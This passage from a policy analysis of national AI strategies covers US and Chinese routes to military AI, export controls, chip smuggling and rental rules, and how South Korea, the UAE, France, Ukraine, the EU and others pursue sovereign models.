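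Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which the military depends. With a closed model, agencies can enforce this only by contract, and Nguyen notes that the final sanction, ending the contract, also deprives the military of the model. Holding the weights would avoid this problem, but the memorandum does not mention this, and its main emphasis is still on rapid access to frontier models, which are closed.

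Michael Horowitz, a theorist of military adoption who later worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change in the replacement for the Biden memorandum. He asks how the United States gains from losing the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

### What export controls do to each Chinese route

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have obtained computing power by buying weaker or specially licensed chips, smuggling restricted ones, renting time in foreign data centres, and using Huawei's chips.

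The United States has repeatedly loosened and tightened licensing. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved the export of 879,868 chips to Chinese firms, out of 3.4 million requested (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which another American department had designated as military companies. Many of the chips were Nvidia H200s, which have the same rated performance as the H100. If all were of that class, they would roughly equal Huawei's entire output this year. However, the records list the orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending these chips to China.

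Smuggling is harder to measure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by all routes through 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found that restricted chips also reach China through universities. Such channels suit military laboratories, which may need very few chips. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in 2025 could get them through a channel far too small to supply a company training a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* argues that even the larger flows fall short of the millions of chips needed to significantly narrow the gap with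 American firms.

Export controls barred Chinese firms from importing the best chips, but until November 2026 the firms could legally rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. In the middle of that month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop such rentals from defeating the controls on physical shipments.

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give customers from China, or from 21 other embargoed countries and Macau, more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that limit as about 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s. The supplier must collect the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts against the sale.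 Existing providers above the limit have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers training a model on a Chinese firm's behalf.

The limit leaves a data centre enough chips to run a model but not to train a leading one. At 32 H100s a copy, a data centre could run 23 copies of Kimi K3 for Chinese customers. xAI's cluster for training Grok 4 had more than 260 times as many chips as the limit allows. Digitally linked data centres count as one, so a developer can't get around the limit by splitting a training run between them. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have never been exported.

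China's limited access to the best chips mainly affects the open route. Private developers such as Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek need large clusters to train each new general model, and the best chips were abroad. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of compute, while DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. The next open models may therefore come later or be weaker. Moonshot has also been accused of training models partly on restricted chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded, but they suggest that Chinese developers could depend heavily on foreign clusters.

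State enterprises lose much less from the rental rule. A grid company is unlikely to send its fault records to a Malaysian data centre, and it can fine-tune a small model on a modest number of Chinese chips. The controls on memory and manufacturing equipment matter more to it because they limit how many of these chips Huawei can make. Another part of the November rule also matters more, because it makes it harder for foreign factories to produce chips of Chinese design. State firms often start from private developers' open models, so a slowdown in the development of those models would affect state firms after a delay.

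### Open models as influence

Two 2026 RAND studies compare the countries' strategies by the effects of openness abroad. Daniels and Dohmen find that both national plans promote open models, though in different ways and with different levels of detail, and that developers in both countries use them to gain influence. They want Washington to support open developers more strongly, recalibrate export controls, and give firms incentives to use permissive licences. Chinese firms have already moved toward more permissive licences. Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, but its 2025 Qwen3 models can be used for almost any purpose.

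Openness makes China's AI easier to promote abroad. According to CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins*, many countries see American AI as closed models that run on someone else's computers, under terms Washington can change at any time. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models also reinforce its industrial dominance.

The effect on ordinary users may be smaller. In the other RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) found that China engages more countries on AI than the United States does, and does so earlier and more often. But they doubt that embassies sway everyday users, most of whom never notice the price difference because the chatbots have free versions. China's diplomacy may matter more for agreements between governments and large corporate deals.

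Influence is also different from a qualitative edge. A ministry that builds on Qwen may come to depend on Alibaba for the next version, which helps Beijing, but the ministry has the same model as the PLA.

### Ratings

| Route | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | **Moderate.** It has the chips, money and researchers to lead, but its best models are closed and its largest open ones trail China's. | **Strong but vulnerable.** Many private developers publish near-frontier models. They depend on foreign chips, and probably on distillation, both of which Washington is restricting. |
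| State-backed firms with exclusive data | **Strong in military data, moderate elsewhere.** It has combat experience, vast intelligence archives and able contractors. Pooling civilian data is slower, and Congress has not funded Genesis at the level the White House wants. | **Strong in policing and industry, weak in combat data.** The state can direct its enterprises and supply police video to firms. Data silos persist, the PLA has little recent war experience, and Huawei's chip output is small. |

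## The capacities of other states for each route

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. They also produced all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, as cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Other governments can't match either country, so they have to choose which parts of AI to own and which to get from others. Many call this approach "sovereign AI", a term that can mean anything from a domestically trained model to a preference for local suppliers.

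### The risk of borrowing

The main case in *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, is the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models worldwide because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in time. The order bound the models' supplier, so customers who reached them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. Spreading its work over two clouds would not have protected a ministry.

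Two weeks later Washington exempted some trusted partners from the licence rule for the more specialised of the two models. Producer states can therefore restore access selectively, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect them to attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

Satellite navigation is a precedent for states building their own substitute for a foreign technology they could lose access to. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A substitute for frontier AI would be harder to sustain, because a model falls behind within months, while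 satellites last for years.

Open models are the cheaper insurance for other states, but most of the strong ones are Chinese. In February the Tony Blair Institute estimated that Chinese models made up 50% to 60% of recent new open-model adoption and American ones 25% to 30%. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that adopting Chinese models uncritically only replaces one dependency with another.

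Dependence on a closed service is more severe than dependence on an open model, because an order can end the service overnight, while a downloaded model keeps working and only gradually becomes outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski say a state could still lose the open option in two ways. China could withhold future models, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model against its interests. The United States could also regulate which foreign models its firms and allies may use, which would put both of a dependent state's options under American control. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights at home with enough chips to run them, because a government can close a hosting service as easily as an API.

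The June cut-off may prove to be an exception, since access returned within three weeks and American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they generalise from a single case, but they note that a June executive order also created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Even a rare cut-off could be disruptive. The Pentagon expected to need about seven months to replace Claude, and a ministry with no fallback would have no model while it made the same switch.

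### Training a model at home

Training its own model is a state's surest way to avoid relying on a foreign supplier, but the cost keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski use Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, a government that can afford one such run this year and keeps its budget flat could pay for 29% to 42% of a frontier run next year and 8% to 17% the year after. Better algorithms make old capabilities cheaper, so the government could still build something like the previous year's best model.

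**South Korea** ran into this problem within about a year. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build large models that reach 95% of the performance of the world's best systems. Companies use government-owned chips, and the weakest teams are eliminated at each stage. Three teams remain, from SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* quotes the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that the gap had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April. Ministry officials met about ten industry experts, who reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on an entirely different scale.

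South Korea plans a second programme, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* gives a start date of March 2027, after a competitive tender. The state will take equity in the project, and companies will have to match its funding. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data.

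The Korean sum comes to about $290,000 a chip. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a 100,000-chip cluster imply $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so the Korean money presumably pays for much more than chips. If private investors match the state in full, the programme will have about $7 billion. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so Korea's budget would have been competitive that year, three years before the programme starts. Nam describes the aim as competing with the leading Chinese open models, which is more modest than overtaking the Americans.

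Ryu credits the first contest with taking a Korean model to third place in Artificial Analysis's global rankings. This is hard to reconcile with CNAS's list of fifty American and Chinese models, unless the ranking counts countries or the Korean model is newer than the list. The contest will continue, but *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports confusion about how the two programmes will divide the work. Funding is less of a concern for now. The National Assembly passed the science ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December, with 9.4 trillion won for the country's AI transformation (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026).

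**The UAE** has far more money, and has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Much of its ambition is in infrastructure, including a planned five-gigawatt campus. The models it trains are comparatively small. Falcon-Emirati, one of the newest models in the open-weight Falcon family from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, has 7 billion parameters, one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of Emirati Arabic, and beat every open Arabic and multilingual model in the comparison, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*.

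Hakim Hacid, the institute's chief AI researcher, told the state news agency WAM that Falcon proves good models don't need vast computing resources (*UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities*, 2026). The Alyah result supports this for a dialect that large developers neglect, but it is weak evidence about coding or hacking, where size matters more. Militaries would probably use such models to understand speech that commercial models handle badly, as Israel's Unit 8200 wanted to do.

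The UAE's AI university goes further in openness. In September it published K2 Horizon, six "fully open" models, one small enough to run on a watch (Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*). But the country's chips and much of its hardware expertise come from the United States, whose export rules govern both.

**Switzerland** is the clearest example of a state developing a public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to develop Apertus, and released it in September 2025 with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of K3's total. Outsiders can inspect how the developers built Apertus, which few commercial models allow. This openness suits hospitals, courts and schools, but it gives Switzerland no capability edge because other countries can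 use the model too.

**Britain** has settled for a middle course. A consortium of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, the government's supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying skilled people, testing capacity and the ability to run models at home. It can't buy guaranteed access to American models and has to negotiate for it.

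### France and Mistral

France is taking the state-backed route through a private company, Mistral, without state ownership. The French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025 that covers every branch and several public bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral's models will run on French infrastructure, and the company will fine-tune them on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Mistral supplies the engineers, and the government gives it contracts and data that no rival can get.

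The ministry already had an open alternative in GenIAl, a platform with a chatbot, translation and summaries. It runs on open-weight models that staff replace regularly, and it passed 100,000 users within about a year of its launch in December 2024. Ministry staff built it themselves to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. France therefore uses open models for office work and pays Mistral for tools adapted to operations, a division much like the one that the American and Chinese cases suggest.

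Mistral's main weakness is scale. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its models were six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese systems and cost more per token. Mistral has since released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and published its weights in late October. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. It is about a third of the size of K3. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia accelerators for it, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026). That is fewer than half the number that Korea plans to buy.

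Mistral's commercial pitch also depends on the June shutdown. It is aiming Large 4 at businesses that fear losing access to closed AI (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral needs income from beyond the French state to pay for its next model, and these customers might provide it.

France has found it harder to get defence money from its neighbours. It wanted European funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme with Mistral and the arms makers Thales and Safran. The shortlisted bids had around ten manufacturers from several countries, and evaluators judged Arcadia too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). Other governments may see a national champion as another foreign supplier, even though it reassures its own government.

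France's arms procurement agency is also rewriting its contract clauses so that new systems can integrate AI from start-ups and from the defence ministry's AI agency (La Lettre, *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI*, 2026). This may matter as much as the choice of model, because if a radar or command post accepts software only from its manufacturer, the ministry can't install a better French model when one appears.

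### Adapting someone else's model

Ukraine is building its national language model, Syaivo, by training Google's open-weight Gemma on Ukrainian language, law and history. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Розробку національної LLM "Сяйво" планують завершити в листопаді цього року* (2026) reports that the mobile operator Kyivstar funds and develops the model, while the digital ministry coordinates experts and prepares data. It also reports that the team had moved from Gemma 3 to the newer Gemma 4, but Minfin's *Украина готовит собственный аналог ChatGPT* (2026), published in October, still names Gemma 3.

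Data have been the main difficulty. The team is collecting and checking text from about 90 public bodies, media outlets and universities. The state archives have supplied 10 terabytes, some of which staff must first scan from paper. RBC-Ukraine's *От "Дії" до "Мрії"* reports that more than 70 specialists judge the model's answers. The schedule has slipped from mid-November, with a test version now due by the end of the year and public access in January 2027.

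The ministry intends to publish the base model and the Ukrainian datasets, so the data will be available to everyone, including Russia. Syaivo is meant for public services, and an openly published corpus can't give a military edge. Ukraine gains independence for those services. It prefers models that it can run on its own servers without the supplier's remote control, according to ZN.UA's *Мінцифри обиратиме моделі штучного інтелекту, які працюють на серверах України*. But it will rely on Google or another developer for the next base model.

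Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimates show why this route is popular.

| What a state buys | Rough cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic servers that run open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps services going if a foreign supplier withdraws |
| A fine-tuned national model | Single-digit millions | Covers languages and fields the market ignores |
| Staff and independent testing | Tens of millions a year | Lets the state judge and operate what it has |

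A state that spent $100 million on servers, $5 million on a model and $30 million on staff would pay $135 million in its first year, about 4% of the Korean government's contribution to its frontier programme. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the servers could cost more if many officials used a model as large as K3 at once.

Singapore has made a similar choice, and its national AI programme now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Centre for Future Generations. India fits this group less well. Like Ukraine, it prioritises local usefulness over the frontier, and its government supports Sarvam, which trains models on Indian languages for use in health and education. But India depends on foreign capital and hardware, and it has acquired a supercomputer with American chips and Emirati money.

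### More data than machines

Ukraine also lacks the computing power to make full use of its valuable data. Its combat footage has attracted German and British partners, who bring engineers and money on terms that keep the footage under Ukrainian control. A state in this position can offer access to its data in exchange for the compute it lacks.

Kyivstar's plans show how far Ukraine is from doing without such partners. In June the company signed a memorandum of understanding on a sovereign AI data centre with its main shareholder, VEON, and the economy ministry, but this is still a statement of intent. Kyivstar's chief executive argues that the country should build now rather than wait for the war to end, and that foreign investment would reduce the risk (Interfax-Ukraine's *Kyivstar aims to become leading AI player in Ukraine* (2026)). The company's third-quarter net profit of $99 million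 is ample for fine-tuning, but a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs almost $40 billion, and even a small fraction of that capacity would cost several quarters' profits.

The Centre for Future Generations argues that in high-risk fields, the specialised data needed to adapt a model can be harder to obtain than the model itself, so governments may find the data easier to control. A small state that holds such data has bargaining power that it could not get by downloading model weights. This advantage shrinks as the data age or as rivals collect their own.

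### Under sanctions

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia or Iran, and American rules bar the sale of advanced chips to both countries. Open weights matter most to states like these, because sanctions on companies can't stop them from downloading publicly available files.

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, disclosed in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. The state-controlled bank Sber has trained and published large models of its own, but each new generation needs more of the chips that sanctions make scarce.

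Running a finished model is easier than training one, since a few dozen smuggled chips are enough even for K3. Iran could do the same with smaller models and fewer chips. Since the 2026 war, any large cluster on its territory would also be an obvious target. Open models give the armed forces of both countries a minimum level of capability, but no edge over the United States, which can use the same models as well as closed ones.

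### Europe's shared computing and data

European governments are trying to pool their resources because none has enough alone. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the EU has 5% to 6% of the world's AI compute, against about 75% for the United States. The EU already runs 19 AI Factories, which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. A larger plan, InvestAI, is meant to mobilise €200 billion, partly for "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each.

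The plan has grown since Woodward and Rogoyski counted four or five such sites. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, spoke in November of seven at about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). If each has 100,000 processors, the seven will hold 700,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000 and a stated path to a million. Europe would also import the processors, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

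A gigafactory that rents capacity to hundreds of firms strengthens European industry but doesn't guarantee a shared model. A frontier training run would need most of one site for months, and 27 governments would have to agree on whose run came first. The EU does fund joint models. The OpenEuroLLM consortium is building multilingual ones, and the newly announced Frontier AI Initiative is to pursue a European frontier model. Arcadia's rejection suggests that projects with partners in several countries will win joint money more easily, even if one company could do the work faster.

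Data are harder to pool. The EU has 27 separate regimes for healthcare data alone, so a company training a diagnostic model has to deal with member states one at a time. To address this, the EU is creating common data spaces with shared access rules. The regulation for the health data space came into force in 2025, but most of its provisions on reusing records for research apply only from 2029. A comparable pool of military data would require countries to share classified sensor recordings, which many struggle to share even between their own armed services. For now, Ukraine's data-sharing agreements with Germany and Britain are the more practical European example.

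Public purchasing may work faster than either. The Centre for Future Generations proposes directing more of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual procurement to European open-weight developers, which would give them income without subsidies. It doesn't want to make open models compulsory, because governments would then have to accept worse models for some tasks. It also reports fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies for advanced AI engineers, a shortage that purchasing won't fix quickly.

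### Small and fast

Some analysts think smaller states should stop worrying about models and rely on speed. Bego (2026), in a Chatham House paper on defence investment and AI, divides the contest into three races: to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. If investors lost patience with frontier spending, attention would shift to cheaper open models and smaller countries' prospects would improve. Small countries also benefit more from close cooperation between industry and the armed forces, because they can concentrate scarce resources on a few shared aims.

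Some evidence supports this. Singapore and the UAE both rank well above the United States in AI adoption. According to its acting digital minister in the Tony Blair Institute's paper, Ukraine rose from 102nd to fifth in the world for digital government services in six years. It built an air-raid warning app in days and extended it nationwide within weeks. A small force also has fewer units to retrain and fewer old systems to replace, which should help with the organisational obstacles Horowitz describes.

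But being small can also slow adoption. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems with few staff and can't absorb AI defences even when attackers use AI against them, and they extend the argument to states. Much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which flaws to patch first, needs competent people rather than a frontier model, and a small country may have only a few dozen such people. Even an agile government can be held up waiting for cleaned data, as Syaivo's delays show.

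Bego's paper covers markets and investment, not the battlefield value of AI, so its case for small states doesn't directly apply to war. A state that adopts an open model quickly can beat a slower neighbour that has the same model, which is the comparison that matters to most small states. Against a great power with better models, more chips and its own combat data, fast adoption would have to make up for all three disadvantages.

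| Group | Cases | Route | What it buys | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train their own models | South Korea, UAE, Switzerland | State money and domestic training, often with open release | Skills, local languages and a model nobody can withdraw | Foreign chips, and costs that rise every year |
| Back a domestic firm | France | Defence contracts and data for Mistral | A capable supplier under national law | Capital and compute; neighbours' reluctance to fund it |
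| Adapt foreign open models | Ukraine, Singapore | Gemma or Qwen with local data | Public services on home servers for a few million dollars | Clean data, and the original developer's next release |
| Hold rare data but little compute | Ukraine | Access to data in exchange for help | Allies' engineers, money and machines | Compute, and data that age quickly |
| Face sanctions | Russia, Iran | Open models on scarce chips | A usable model despite the sanctions | Chips for training the next one |
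| Pool resources | EU members | Shared computing, data rules and procurement | Scale that most members can't afford alone | Agreement among 27 governments, imported chips and too few engineers |
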